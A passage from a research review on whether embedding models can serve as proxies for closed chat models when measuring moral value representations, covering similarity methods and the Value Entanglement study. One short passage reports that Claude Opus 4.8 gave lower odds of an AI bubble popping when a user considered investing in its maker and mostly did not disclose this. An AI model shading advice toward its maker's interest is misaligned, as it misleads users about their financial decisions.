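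These were factual questions with one-token answers. Billa first tried a more varied set of tasks, from arithmetic to analogies, and found no significant correlation (0.18) until he replaced them with pairs of matching format. Value judgements vary in format at least as much and usually take many tokens to express, so his measure may not work for them. It also predicts success by concept and layer, not by input. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the input matters, since the same push can move a model when it is undecided about a case and have no effect when it is confident.

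The demand for an intervention is therefore hard to satisfy. Steering along a moral direction may fail because the model doesn't use that direction, but also because the researcher picked the wrong layer or chose cases where the model's answers were too strongly fixed to shift. A failure is informative when the same procedure has changed the model's answers to comparable questions.

The most serious limitation is that outsiders can't use any of these procedures on closed models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude. The companies that make these models could run the tests, but others would have to take the results on trust.

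Outsiders can study open models and hope that closed ones are similar. Some evidence from open models supports this. Liu and colleagues compared the table of similarities between values across their Olmo and Qwen models and found an average correlation of 0.84. Billa's measure, taken on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, predicted the effects of steering on Llama 3.1 8B with a correlation of 0.85. However, all of these models are far smaller than the leading closed ones. Post-training also differs between companies, and it weakened the value geometry in the models that Abootorabi and colleagues tested. An open model is therefore only a proxy for GPT-5.4, as OpenAI's embedding model is. The open model has the advantage of generating text, and the embedding model has the advantage of coming from the same company. Which advantage matters more for approximating GPT-5.4's hidden states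 is an empirical question.

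## Does an embedding model share the geometry of the model that generates text?

Having the same maker helps a proxy only if the two models have similar geometry, meaning that they arrange texts in a similar way. Descriptions of actions that lie close together in OpenAI's embedding space would then also lie close together in GPT-5.4's hidden states. Whether the geometries match depends on which network the embedding model started from and how far it moved from that network in later training.

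### From language model to embedding model

Many current embedding models start as language models. Developers remove the part of the network that turns hidden states into next-token probabilities, and reduce the last layer's hidden states to one vector, a step called pooling. At OpenAI, Neelakantan, Xu and colleagues (2022, *Text and Code Embeddings by Contrastive Pre-Training*) added a marker to the end of each text and used the hidden state at that marker. At Google, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Gemini Embedding*) averaged the hidden states of all the tokens and passed the average through a new layer that outputs 3,072 numbers.

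Google's engineers also changed which words each hidden state can depend on. In a typical generating model, a word's hidden state can depend only on that word and the words before it. In "He kept the wallet until he could return it", the state at "kept" can't depend on "return". In Gemini Embedding, every token's state can depend on the whole sentence, so the states can differ from Gemini's even before any further training.

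The further training is contrastive, which means that the network learns to tell a text's partner from other texts. Each training example is a pair of related texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it, and the other passages in the same batch serve as wrong answers. For a question q with the right passage p, the loss is

loss = −log [ exp(sim(q, p)/τ) / sum over all passages pⱼ of exp(sim(q, pⱼ)/τ) ]

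Here sim is the cosine and τ is a constant that determines how much small differences in cosine count. Suppose τ is 0.1, the right passage has a cosine of 0.8 with the question, and two wrong ones have 0.6 and 0.2. The fraction in brackets is then 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the cosine of the closer wrong passage rises to 0.75, the fraction falls to 0.62 and the loss rises to 0.48. Training lowers the loss by pulling partners together and pushing other texts away.

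The resulting geometry therefore depends on which texts the developers pair. Neelakantan and colleagues paired neighbouring pieces of text from the internet, and Google's first training stage paired the titles of web pages with passages from them. The model can often identify a text's partner by topic alone. A page titled "What happened to my lost wallet" could contain a story about a stranger who returned it or one who kept it, so encoding the moral difference between these stories does little to reduce the loss. The loss also doesn't reward keeping the information that a model needs to predict the next word, but much of that information may survive because the network starts out with it.

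Later training can also strengthen a distinction. Lee and colleagues added synthetic datasets for classifying sentiment and product reviews, which presumably taught the embedding model to separate praise from complaint. As a result, a direction from bad to good could be clearer in the embeddings than in Gemini's hidden states, and it could mix moral goodness with product quality. A researcher who found value entanglement in these embeddings would need to rule out this training as the source before attributing the entanglement to Gemini.

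OpenAI's results show how much the choice of pairs matters. Its largest 2022 embedding model averaged 71.1 on tests that compare a model's similarity scores with human ones, and 80.3 after further training on pairs in which one sentence follows from the other. Neelakantan and colleagues note that similarity has no single definition, and ask whether "Jack loves Jill" and "Mary loves chocolates" are similar.

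### What the companies disclose

OpenAI disclosed that its 2022 embedding models started as GPT-3 models with 300 million to 175 billion parameters, but it has said less about the models that researchers use now. OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates*, which introduced text-embedding-3-large on 25 January 2024, does not name a base model. OpenAI's *Embeddings FAQ* still describes that generation as its newest. Text-embedding-3-large cannot be a modified GPT-5.4, because the versions of GPT-5.4 that Cho and colleagues questioned date from March 2026. It might descend from an older GPT model or from a network that OpenAI trained separately.

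Google discloses more. Lee and colleagues state that Gemini Embedding started from Gemini's parameters, and Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gemini Embedding 2*, state the same of its successor. But neither account of the architecture specifies the version or size of Gemini, or whether it had already been post-trained. Google has released many Gemini models, so an embedding model initialised from Gemini may not share starting weights with the one a researcher is questioning. Google also averaged the weights of several training runs to get the final network.

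### Ways to compare two spaces

Researchers can't compare an embedding with a hidden state number by number. The two vectors may have different lengths, and even when the lengths match, the tenth number in one has no particular connection with the tenth in the other. Jeliński and colleagues avoided this problem by describing each sentence by its similarity to each of a list of anchor sentences. Other methods also rely on relations between items.

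**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** compares two tables of similarities. The researcher runs the same items through both models, computes the similarity of every pair in each space, and correlates the two lists:

r = correlation over all pairs (i, j) of sim_A(i, j) with sim_B(i, j)

This method requires the same items in both spaces but no matching of coordinates, so it can even compare a model's hidden states with its behaviour. Its weakness is that it combines all the differences between items into one figure. If the sentences vary mainly in topic, a high correlation mainly shows that the two models group topics in similar ways.

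**Centred kernel alignment (CKA)** also compares tables of relations. The researcher subtracts the average vector in each space, computes the inner product of every pair of items, and takes the cosine between the two tables as if each were one long vector:

CKA = sum of K_A(i, j) K_B(i, j) / √[sum of K_A(i, j)² × sum of K_B(i, j)²]

K_A and K_B are the tables of inner products, and a score of 1 is a perfect match. Rotating or uniformly enlarging a space doesn't change the score. Because CKA uses inner products, it depends mostly on the directions along which items vary most, so a large difference along a direction where items vary little may barely change the score. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites work showing that CKA can change a lot while a network's function barely changes, and warns against treating CKA as evidence that two models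 can do the same task.

**Nearest-neighbour overlap** measures local agreement. For each item, the researcher lists its k nearest neighbours in each space and counts how many appear in both lists. If three of five match, the overlap is 3/5 = 0.60. Some researchers instead divide by the number of distinct neighbours across both lists, which gives 3/7 = 0.43. Either way, the method ignores everything outside the neighbourhoods. Two spaces could both place thefts near other thefts and rescues near other rescues, but differ in whether thefts are closer to lies or to rescues.

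**A linear map** tests whether one space can predict positions in the other. The researcher finds the matrix W that minimises

sum over training items of |W a − b|²

where a and b are an item's vectors in the two spaces, and then tests the map on new items. The new items are essential because a map, like a probe with thousands of weights, can fit its training items by coincidence. A stricter version permits only rotations and reflections, which keep all distances the same. A good map shows that the embedding contains information about the hidden state. It doesn't show that a value direction built in the embedding space corresponds to one built in the hidden states, because W can stretch minor directions and shrink major ones. The average error can also be low even if the map predicts the moral direction badly.

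Unlike the methods above, **unpaired translation** doesn't need both models' vectors for the same items. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system called vec2vec on two collections of embeddings, each from a different model and from different texts. It converts vectors from both models into a common space, and from there into either model's space. During training, other networks learn to distinguish its translations from real embeddings, while vec2vec learns to produce translations that they can't distinguish. It is also trained to recover the original vector after translating it into the other model's space and back, and to preserve the relations between items.

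After training on a million passages per model, vec2vec translated embeddings from IBM's Granite model into the space of a Google model called GTR, and the right target was the closest of about 8,000 candidates 99% of the time. Fifty thousand passages from one of the two models were almost enough, but ten thousand were far too few. The method was less reliable on unfamiliar material such as hospital records, where accuracy ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the pair of models. Accuracy was between 0% and 72% for translation between text embeddings and those of CLIP, a model trained partly on images.

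All the models in these experiments were embedding models, and Jha and colleagues limit their claim to networks "trained with the same objective and modality". Embedding models and generating models have different objectives, so the claim, even if fully confirmed, would not cover using one as a proxy for the other. A translation can also pick the right passage out of thousands by its topic without preserving small moral differences.

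### Why crowded vectors look alike

The translation experiments also show that a high cosine can be misleading. When Jha and colleagues used a simpler matching method to translate embeddings from Granite to a model called GTE, its output had an average cosine of 0.85 with the correct targets. But it almost never ranked the correct target first, and on average ranked it about 2,700th out of 8,192. Vec2vec ranked the correct target first 95% of the time, although its average cosine was only slightly higher, at 0.87.

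This can happen when all of a model's vectors point in roughly the same direction, like lines inside a narrow cone, as the vectors of Pellert and colleagues' questionnaire items did. If every vector has a shared part of length c and a part of its own of length 1, two items whose individual parts are unrelated have a cosine of

c² / (c² + 1)

With c = 3 this is 0.90. The remedy that Pellert and colleagues used, subtracting the average vector, is known as mean-centring.

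Crowding distorts RSA when the length of the shared part varies between vectors. If the length is the same in every vector, the shared part shifts and compresses all the cosines in the same way, and the correlation between the tables doesn't change. But suppose the length is 3 for common words and 1 for rare ones. Two unrelated common words then have a cosine of 0.90, two unrelated rare words 0.50, and a mixed pair 0.67. RSA would treat these differences as differences in meaning, and two models that both had them would appear to represent meaning similarly. Mean-centring removes the average shared part but not the variation around it, so it only partly solves the problem.

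### What contrastive training does to the geometry

The most direct way to test an embedding model as a proxy would be to compare it with the language model it was built from, using the same moral sentences. Lee and colleagues list several embedding models built from Mistral 7B, whose weights are public, so researchers could run this test, but the available evidence is less direct.

Chan and colleagues studied pairs of language models in which the second was made by training the first further. They used the same recipe to make an embedding model from each, and compared the hidden states of tokens in passages of written-out reasoning. The table gives the average overlap between nearest neighbours across layers, calculated by the stricter formula, in which two lists of five neighbours that share three score 3/7 rather than 3/5.

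| Models compared | 5 nearest | 50 nearest |
|---|---|---|
| Language models before and after reinforcement learning | 0.455 | 0.577 |
| Embedding models made from these two | 0.451 | 0.531 |
| Language models before and after supervised fine-tuning | 0.052 | 0.132 |
| Embedding models made from these two | 0.069 | 0.091 |

An overlap of 0.45 means that about three of the five nearest neighbours match. For the pair related by reinforcement learning, contrastive training raised the already high CKA but didn't restore the lost neighbours. The two embedding models had similar overall layouts, but many of their nearest neighbours differed, even though they started from closely related models and were trained the same way. A commercial proxy and its chatbot are unlikely to be this similar, because the chatbot never goes through contrastive training.

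The supervised pair shared very few neighbours, which is a concern for proxies because developers commonly fine-tune chatbots on example responses. However, the fine-tuning here turned a mathematics model into one that writes out long chains of reasoning, which is a bigger change than many. The figures are also for single tokens, and whole sentences might keep more of their neighbours.

Benchmarks for embedding models hardly register such differences. Chan and colleagues tested four pairs of models related by reinforcement learning on three sets of search, classification and similarity tasks, and the average scores within a pair never differed by more than 0.7 points. *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (2026) reports that contrastive training changed several versions of a language model, including degraded ones, so much that benchmarks could no longer distinguish between the starting versions.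 A high benchmark score is therefore poor evidence that an embedding model has preserved what was distinctive about its parent.

Taking the embedding from the last layer may widen the difference between the two models' geometries. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models before and after ordinary fine-tuning and found the largest changes in the later layers. If contrastive training follows the same pattern, it changes the last layer more than the middle layers, where Zhang and colleagues' value probes usually worked best.

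### Eight models and 5,000 nouns

*From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how well outside measures match hidden states. They tested how much of a model's internal geometry a researcher could recover from the model's answers alone. They collected over 17.5 million responses to 5,000 common English nouns from eight open chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen.

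The researchers used two tasks from psychology. In forced choice, the model received a cue word and 16 candidates, and picked the two most closely related to the cue. The researchers ran 313 rounds per cue so that every other noun appeared as a candidate exactly once. In free association, the model listed five words it associated with the cue, and repeated this 126 times per cue. For each task, the researchers counted how often each response followed each cue, gave less weight to responses that were common across cues, and treated two cues as similar if they drew similar responses.

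They then extracted each noun's hidden states at every layer after the starting vectors, subtracted the average vector, and computed the cosine between each pair of nouns. They used RSA on 500,000 sampled pairs to measure how closely these cosines matched five other tables of similarities. The correlations are averages over all the models, layers and prompts.

| Source of the similarities | Correlation with hidden states |
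|---|---|
| Average of the other seven models' hidden states | 0.74 |
| The model's own forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText (fixed word vectors) | 0.20 |
| The model's own free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

The other models' hidden states were by far the best guide. This favours using an open language model, or better still an average of several, rather than an embedding model as a proxy for a closed model. But the study included no modern embedding model. The nearest equivalents, FastText and BERT, are much older and lack the contrastive training used to produce modern ones. BERT may also have done badly partly because of crowding, since Schiekiera and colleagues describe mean-centring for the hidden states but not for BERT's vectors. A model such as text-embedding-3-large might do considerably better than 0.20, but none of these studies tested this.

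Forced choice did much better than free association, even though both tasks used the same models and cue words. In forced choice, every cue gets responses from the same fixed set of words, so any two cues are easy to compare. Free associations are spread over a huge vocabulary, so two related cues may share few responses. The advantage of forced choice was especially large for abstract nouns, such as those for thoughts, attributes and feelings, which are closer to the language of values than words for plants or food are.

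The results also depended on the text around each noun when the researchers extracted its hidden states. They used three prompts (a question about the word's meaning and the instructions for each of the two tasks) and 50 ordinary web sentences, whose hidden states they averaged. Forced choice correlated at 0.43 to 0.46 with states from the three prompts and at 0.35 with states from the web sentences. The correlation for the average of the other models dropped further, from about 0.80 to 0.57. Forced choice matched the hidden states best around 30% of the way through the network with the prompts, but around 72% with the web sentences. A researcher who checks a proxy against one layer and one prompt could easily get a different answer with another layer or prompt.

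Comparing nearest neighbours gave the same ranking at the top. With 200 neighbours per noun, the other models' average overlapped with the hidden states by 0.56 and forced choice by 0.29, compared with 0.04 for random lists.

These correlations don't show whether forced choice detects anything specific to one model or only the structure that all the models share. To find out, Schiekiera and colleagues trained a regression to predict a model's hidden-state similarities from those of FastText, BERT and the average of the other models, and tested it on words it had not seen. These predictors explained 56.9% of the variance on average (R² = 0.569). Adding the model's own forced choices raised R² by an average of 0.022, while adding its free associations raised it by only 0.002. With both added, R² was 0.587, no higher than with forced choice alone. Without mean-centring, forced choice raised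 R² by only 0.004.

The average gain of 0.022 is small, although the gain reached 0.159 for Gemma when the hidden states came from web sentences. Yet a simple classifier that saw only a noun's forced-choice similarities to 1,000 other nouns identified which of the eight models had produced them 99.96% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The models' choices therefore contain plenty of information about which model made them, but most of it apparently doesn't help predict the layout of the hidden states.

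Schiekiera and colleagues note that their vocabulary contains only common English nouns, that the way they grouped the candidates may have affected the results, and that correlations can't show which internal features cause the choices. Nouns are also easier than moral judgements in one respect, because a word like "theft" has a fairly stable meaning, while how wrong it is to take someone's car depends on details elsewhere in the sentence, such as whether the driver was having a heart attack.

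The forced-choice method still has an advantage over any proxy, because it tests the model of interest directly and needs only its text output. A researcher could give GPT-5.4 a deed and ask which two of 16 others are morally most similar to it. The full procedure took over 1.5 million responses per model, but testing a few hundred deeds would require far fewer.

### Why a good overall match can miss a direction

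Even a correlation far above 0.74 wouldn't guarantee that two spaces agree about moral goodness. Suppose the items in a space vary independently along 100 directions at right angles to each other, and equally along each. The inner product of two items is then the sum of 100 products, one per direction. Now delete one direction, which happens to be the moral one. Of the 100 products, 99 remain, so the correlation between the old inner products and the new ones is

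99 / √(100 × 99) = √0.99 ≈ 0.995

The RSA correlation would be almost perfect, even though every item's projection onto the moral direction is now zero. If the items had half as much variance along the moral direction as along each of the others, the correlation would have been even higher, about 0.999.

A researcher working only with the new space might not notice that anything was missing. If she subtracted the average vector for her examples of bad deeds from the average for her examples of good deeds, she would almost certainly still get a direction, but it would consist of incidental differences between the two groups, such as more hospitals in one and more weapons in the other.

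Two spaces can also share a moral direction when their inner products barely correlate. Suppose two spaces of 100 directions share the moral direction and are otherwise unrelated. Each inner product is a sum of 100 terms, one per direction, and the two spaces have only one of those terms in common, so their inner products correlate at 1/100 = 0.01. The two spaces would still give every deed exactly the same moral score. We therefore can't conclude from BERT's 0.11 in the study of nouns that its moral direction is useless, or from the 0.74 that the other models' moral directions are good.

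The example treats all directions as independent and equally important, which isn't true of real spaces. A moral direction in a real network probably overlaps with others, such as sentiment and danger, so deleting it would leave traces there. But the same problem arises in practice. According to OpenAI, developers can shorten text-embedding-3-large vectors from 3,072 numbers to 256 and still beat the full version of text-embedding-ada-002 on a standard benchmark. OpenAI trained the model to tolerate this, so the loss is smaller than if the 256 numbers were chosen arbitrarily. Still, a vector evidently doesn't need all its information to perform well in general, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether the discarded numbers contained something that matters for morality.

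Researchers can make RSA more relevant by choosing items that differ mainly in morality. For example, "She found a wallet and returned it" and "She found a wallet and kept it" share a topic and most of their words. In a set of variations on this pair, moral differences would account for much more of the variation in similarity. A more direct method is to build the moral direction separately in each space, score the same sentences in both, and correlate the scores.

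### What all models share and what one model has to itself

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, gives supporters of proxies a general reason to be optimistic. It is the idea that neural networks converge on a common way of representing the world as they grow. If this is true, a large embedding model should have much the same geometry as a large generating model, whatever each company discloses about its origin. Jha and colleagues regard their translations as evidence for a stronger version of the hypothesis. We would also expect correlations like the 0.74 between one model and the average of seven others, and the 0.84 that Liu and colleagues found between the value similarities of Olmo and Qwen models.

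Some of this agreement may have nothing to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems and found an average CKA of 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between untrained models with random weights. Nearest-neighbour overlap was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). Networks with similar designs evidently process the same text in similar ways before they have learned anything, so a high score between trained models is weak evidence of convergence unless it is compared with the score for untrained ones.

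The same work found that models can have similar hidden states even on problems that none of them can solve. Among four base models, CKA was 0.962 on these problems and 0.827 on problems that all four solved.

These results show that high similarity scores overstate how much models have learned in common, but they don't refute the hypothesis. The study of nouns still found a lot of common structure. For measuring values, though, common structure matters less than where a model differs from other models and from people.

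An embedding model can correlate strongly with the generating model it represents and still fail to show how that model differs from another. Suppose the moral scores of GPT, Gemini and both companies' embedding models each consist of a part that all four share, which accounts for 80% of the variance, and an individual part unrelated to the other three. Each embedding model then correlates 0.80 with its generating model, which most researchers would consider a success. But if a researcher subtracts one embedding model's scores from the other's to find out where GPT and Gemini disagree, the shared part cancels out, and the result is uncorrelated with the actual difference between GPT's and Gemini's scores.

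Google's embedding model might retain some peculiarities of the Gemini version it started from. If so, it would carry some information about what sets Gemini apart. Researchers could test this on open models by checking whether an embedding model predicts its parent model's moral scores better than those of unrelated models. If it doesn't, an embedding model from the same company is no better a proxy than one from a competitor.

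## Do embeddings, hidden states and behaviour agree on the same sentences?

The geometry studies compared whole layouts of nouns or passages, and none scored the same moral sentences in both an embedding space and hidden states. Cho and colleagues came closer in *Value Entanglement*, which measured moral, grammatical and economic goodness in the same sentences using embeddings, hidden states and the models' own ratings.

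The comparison used hidden states only for open models and embeddings only for closed ones, so no model has all three kinds of score. Ratings are the one measure available for both groups.

Leshinskaya and Chakroff had already tried to separate moral value from hedonic value, or pleasantness, in *Value as Semantic Embedding* (2023). They treated value as a quantity that a researcher can read from OpenAI's embeddings for any phrase. Cho and colleagues had two reasons to expect models to mix up such values. English uses "good" for a kind act, a correct sentence and an expensive wine. And when post-training rewards a model for the answer a person preferred, nothing records whether they preferred it for being kinder or for being better written.

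### Seventeen actions in four versions

Each of the study's two sets has 68 sentences, made from 17 actions with four versions of each. Seven actions are good, seven are bad (such as selling counterfeit cancer medicine), and three are neutral (such as taking the elevator).

In the grammar set, the versions have no errors, one error, two or three, or four or more. With four or more, "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" becomes "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes." Donating a kidney is equally good however badly someone describes it, and the human raters' moral and grammatical ratings correlated at only 0.05.

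The price set uses the same 17 actions but adds an object to each scene and varies its price across four levels. For example, the kidney donor notices a watch on the nurse's wrist, which may be a cheap Casio or a Patek Philippe. The criterion here is the logarithm of the object's retail price, so a rise from $20 to $200 counts as much as one from $2,000 to $20,000.

If a model distinguishes the three kinds of good, its grammar ratings should depend only on the errors and its price ratings only on the object.

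### How the models rated the sentences

Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, gave moral and grammatical ratings that correlated at 0.46, so it tended to judge a well-formed sentence as less grammatical if the sentence described something immoral. Cho and colleagues tested 34 generative models, and the table shows six of them.

| Model | Grammar ratings and human moral ratings | Grammar ratings and human grammar ratings | Price ratings and the model's moral ratings | Price ratings and real prices |
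|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.11 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Gemma 3 4B's price ratings were almost unrelated to price. When it was asked what a watch was worth, its answer mostly reflected how good the described deed was. By contrast, all six models' moral ratings correlated with human ones at 0.97 or more and hardly responded to grammar or price.

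Size doesn't fully explain the differences. OLMo 3.1, with 32 billion parameters, did badly, while GPT-OSS, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion, did well. The strongest closed models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed little or no effect on either scale.

The wording of the price sentences may explain some of the apparent confusion of price with virtue. The prompt asks about the purchasable good in the scenario, but several scenes contain more than one. The counterfeit medicine is on sale next to a wall clock, and the vengeful driver hits a car parked beside another. A weak model that priced the fake medicine instead of the clock would give a bad deed a low price rating without conflating any values. Some of the good deeds mention a home, which could raise their ratings in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 evidently picked out the right object, though, so the task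 is possible.

A strong model's values may still affect its other judgements even if its ratings of these sentences are clean. A direct request to rate grammar is a much easier test than the one Claude Opus 4.8 faced in *Value Leakage*, a study of how models' own values affect the information they give. The model put the chance of the AI bubble popping lower when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, its maker, than when the company was OpenAI, and it mostly didn't disclose the influence.

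### What the hidden states contain depends on the layer

To read the hidden states of the open models, Cho and colleagues built one direction for each kind of good. For morality, they used sentences about heroic and terrible deeds. For grammar, they used everyday sentences with and without a mistake, such as "She have completed her homework" and its corrected version. For price, they used names of expensive things, such as "superyacht" and "private island", and cheaper ones, such as "camping tent" and "inflatable pool float". At each layer, they then projected the hidden state of each test sentence's last token onto these directions.

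In Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, the correlation between moral and grammatical projections peaked at 0.75 at layer 21. Its sign, at least, matches the model's behaviour. The examples are unlikely to explain the correlation, because the grammar examples concern homework and football, and each correct sentence describes the same event as its faulty partner. The appendix lists the faulty sentences as the positive examples, but this is presumably a labelling error. If the researchers had built the direction that way, a correlation of 0.75 would mean that the model represents good deeds as less grammatical.

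Whether the measures agree on price depends on the layer. The correlation between moral and economic projections was 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 at layer 17. It also turned negative in the other two models in the main analysis, going from 0.25 to −0.47 in Gemma-2 9B and from 0.33 to −0.56 in Mistral Small 24B.

Qwen's price ratings rose with morality, at 0.73, whereas layer 17 alone would suggest that Qwen associates wickedness with expensive objects and would give higher price ratings to objects in bad scenes. Layer 9 gets the sign right, but its "economic" direction was mainly a second moral direction, and it is doubtful whether it measures price at all. In the study's analysis of variance for that layer, the effect of morality on the economic projections has an F of 74.4, while the effect of price has an F of only 2.5 (p = 0.07). F compares the variation between groups with the variation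 inside them, and is around 1 when a factor has no effect.

It is unclear why the sign reverses, but the choice of examples may be the cause. The expensive examples are luxuries of the very rich, while the cheap ones include a paper aeroplane and a rocking horse, so the direction may run partly from childhood innocence to extravagance. Building directions from ordinary goods at different prices would test this.

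Cho and colleagues also compared each of the three models with its base version. They found that moral projections correlated with grammatical and economic ones in both versions, and concluded that pretraining alone can produce entanglement. In Qwen's middle layers, the two versions were statistically indistinguishable. But in Mistral, the moral–grammatical correlation at layer 21 differed between versions by 1.07, and the moral–economic correlation at layer 18 differed by 1.31. Correlations range from -1 to 1, so a gap larger than 1 means that one version's correlation was positive and the other's negative. An embedding model built from a base model could therefore have an entanglement of the opposite sign to the finished chatbot's.

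### Reversing the morality direction

Next, the researchers intervened on the morality direction while the models were giving their ratings. They mostly used reversal rather than plain ablation.

They first checked that the direction mattered for moral judgement, using moral scenarios from a different study. Intervening on it in Qwen's middle layers lowered the correlation between the model's ratings and human ones from 0.92 to 0.68. Qwen's moral judgement therefore depended on the direction, but only in part. They counted a change as real only if it was larger than the change in unrelated ratings, such as ratings of animals' sizes.

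Reversing the morality direction made Qwen better at judging prices. The correlation between its ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Its grammar ratings also improved. Results for Gemma-2 9B and Mistral Small 24B were similar.

Improvement is stronger evidence than deterioration would have been, because almost any disturbance can make a model worse at a task, but random damage is unlikely to make it better at pricing watches. The size of the improvement is less certain. The figure of 0.55 is the highest among many layers, so it may be high partly by chance, and the starting point of 0.20 is lower than the 0.30 that the study reports for the same model's ordinary price ratings.

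Cho and colleagues describe the conflation as "repaired" by ablation, but reversal doesn't take moral information out of the model. A simple formula shows the difference. Suppose that

price rating = price + (a + b) × morality

where b is the moral influence that passes through the direction at the chosen layer and a is the influence that gets around it. Plain ablation removes b and leaves a bias of a. Reversal changes the sign of b and leaves a bias of a − b. If all the influence passed through the direction, a would be 0, and reversal would merely replace a bias in favour of good deeds with an equal bias against them. The ratings would be no more accurate than before. They did become more accurate, so on this simple model some moral influence must have reached the ratings by other routes, and the reversed component acted as a counterweight to it.

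This may also help to explain why plain ablation gave no reliable results. If a and b are equal, reversal cancels the whole bias while plain ablation removes only half of it, and a smaller gain is easier to lose in the noise. (An earlier version of the paper did report that plain ablation improved the grammar ratings.)

The other two directions gave mixed results. Intervening on the grammar direction made grammar ratings less accurate, as expected, and improved moral ratings at some layers. Intervening on the economic direction had no consistent effect on price ratings. Cho and colleagues suspect that these ratings were already too inaccurate to get much worse, but the result would be the same if the direction had little influence on the model's price ratings.

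In Qwen2.5 7B, hidden states and behaviour agree about grammar, and the intervention links them. For price, whether they agree depends on the layer.

### The embedding models give a different picture

For closed models, the researchers used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and Google's gemini-embedding-001. They built the directions from short phrases; the grammar direction, for example, ran from phrases like "ungrammatical" and "poorly written" to ones like "grammatical" and "well written".

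In OpenAI's embedding space, moral and grammatical projections correlated at 0.80. The moral projections were a good measure of morality, since they correlated at 0.82 with human moral ratings and at about zero with human grammar ratings. The grammatical projections were a poor measure of grammar, since they correlated at only 0.14 with human grammar ratings but at 0.68 with human moral ratings.

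Economic value appeared separate from moral value. The paper's text gives the correlation between moral and economic projections as −0.06, while its results table gives −0.19. Neither differs reliably from zero with 68 sentences. But the economic projections correlated at only 0.27 with real prices, so the economic direction barely measured price. Its low correlation with the moral projections could therefore be due to poor measurement.

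The next table compares the embedding models with generating models from the same companies. "Scores" are projections for the embedding models and ratings for the generating models.

| Source of the scores | Grammar scores and human moral ratings | Grammar scores and human grammar ratings | Price scores and the source's moral scores | Price scores and real prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.68 | 0.14 | −0.19 | 0.27 |
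| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.12 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.05 | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.88 |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.59 | −0.09 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.96 |

The most informative comparison is with GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5.4 models in the study. Its grammar ratings followed grammar and did not vary with morality, but its price ratings rose with the goodness of the deed. In the embedding model, morality affected the grammar measure but not the price measure. Using the embedding model to predict nano's behaviour would therefore have wrongly flagged the grammar ratings and missed the effect of morality on the price ratings.

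Of the GPT models in the table, nano is also the one that the embedding model, text-embedding-3-large, matches least well. The embedding model confused morality with grammar alone and nano confused it with price alone, so the embedding model was wrong about both scales. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.4 mini confused morality with neither, so the embedding model was wrong only about their grammar ratings. GPT-3.5 confused morality with both, so no GPT model in the table fully matches the embedding model. The embedding model gives each sentence one vector, so it can't reproduce the behaviour of both nano and GPT-5.4 mini when they differ on price.

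Google's embedding model did worse. Cho and colleagues describe its grammar results as highly similar to those of OpenAI's model, but its economic projections also followed morality (0.62) and did not follow price (−0.13). Gemini 2.5 Pro showed no important confusion on either scale.

### An echo of something hidden

Cho and colleagues suggest that the newer closed models' underlying representations may still "echo" an entanglement of morality with grammar that their behaviour no longer shows. A model could have mixed the two in pretraining and later learned to answer grammar questions correctly, while the mixture remained in its hidden states.

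Their own results for open models give this idea some support. Morality had no statistically significant effect on Qwen3 14B's grammar ratings (F = 2.2, p = 0.13), which were about as free of its influence as nano's. Yet at layer 19 of the same model, morality clearly affected the projections onto the grammar direction (F = 12.2). So a generating model can rate grammar well even when its hidden states, read this way, mix grammar with morality.

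Qwen3 14B also resembles nano on price. Its price ratings correlated with its moral ratings at 0.76, but at layer 7, the layer the study reports for price, neither morality (F = 1.2) nor price (F = 1.1) had a significant effect on its economic projections. On both scales, then, Qwen3 14B's hidden states differed from its behaviour in the same way that OpenAI's embeddings differed from nano's behaviour. It is risky to treat the mismatch with nano as proof that the embedding model is a bad proxy, because nano's own hidden states might not have matched its behaviour either.

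The echo explains only one direction of the mismatch, though: how a representation can be entangled when behaviour is clean, as with grammar. With price, nano's behaviour is entangled and the embedding is clean, and an echo can't explain why the supposed source of the entanglement is cleaner than the behaviour. Either the embedding model must lack a confusion that nano has, or it must measure price too poorly to reveal it.

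### Other explanations

The grammatical result has at least three explanations that require no entanglement inside GPT-5.4.

The first explanation is that contrastive training makes an embedding model ignore grammar. This is useful for search, where a badly written question should be handled the same way as a well-written one. Some of the information about errors would then be missing from the vector. This fits the correlations of 0.14 and −0.09 between grammatical projections and human grammar ratings, but it doesn't explain why the projections follow morality instead of varying at random. The information also can't have disappeared completely in Google's model, because that model's *moral* projections correlated at 0.33 with human grammar ratings.

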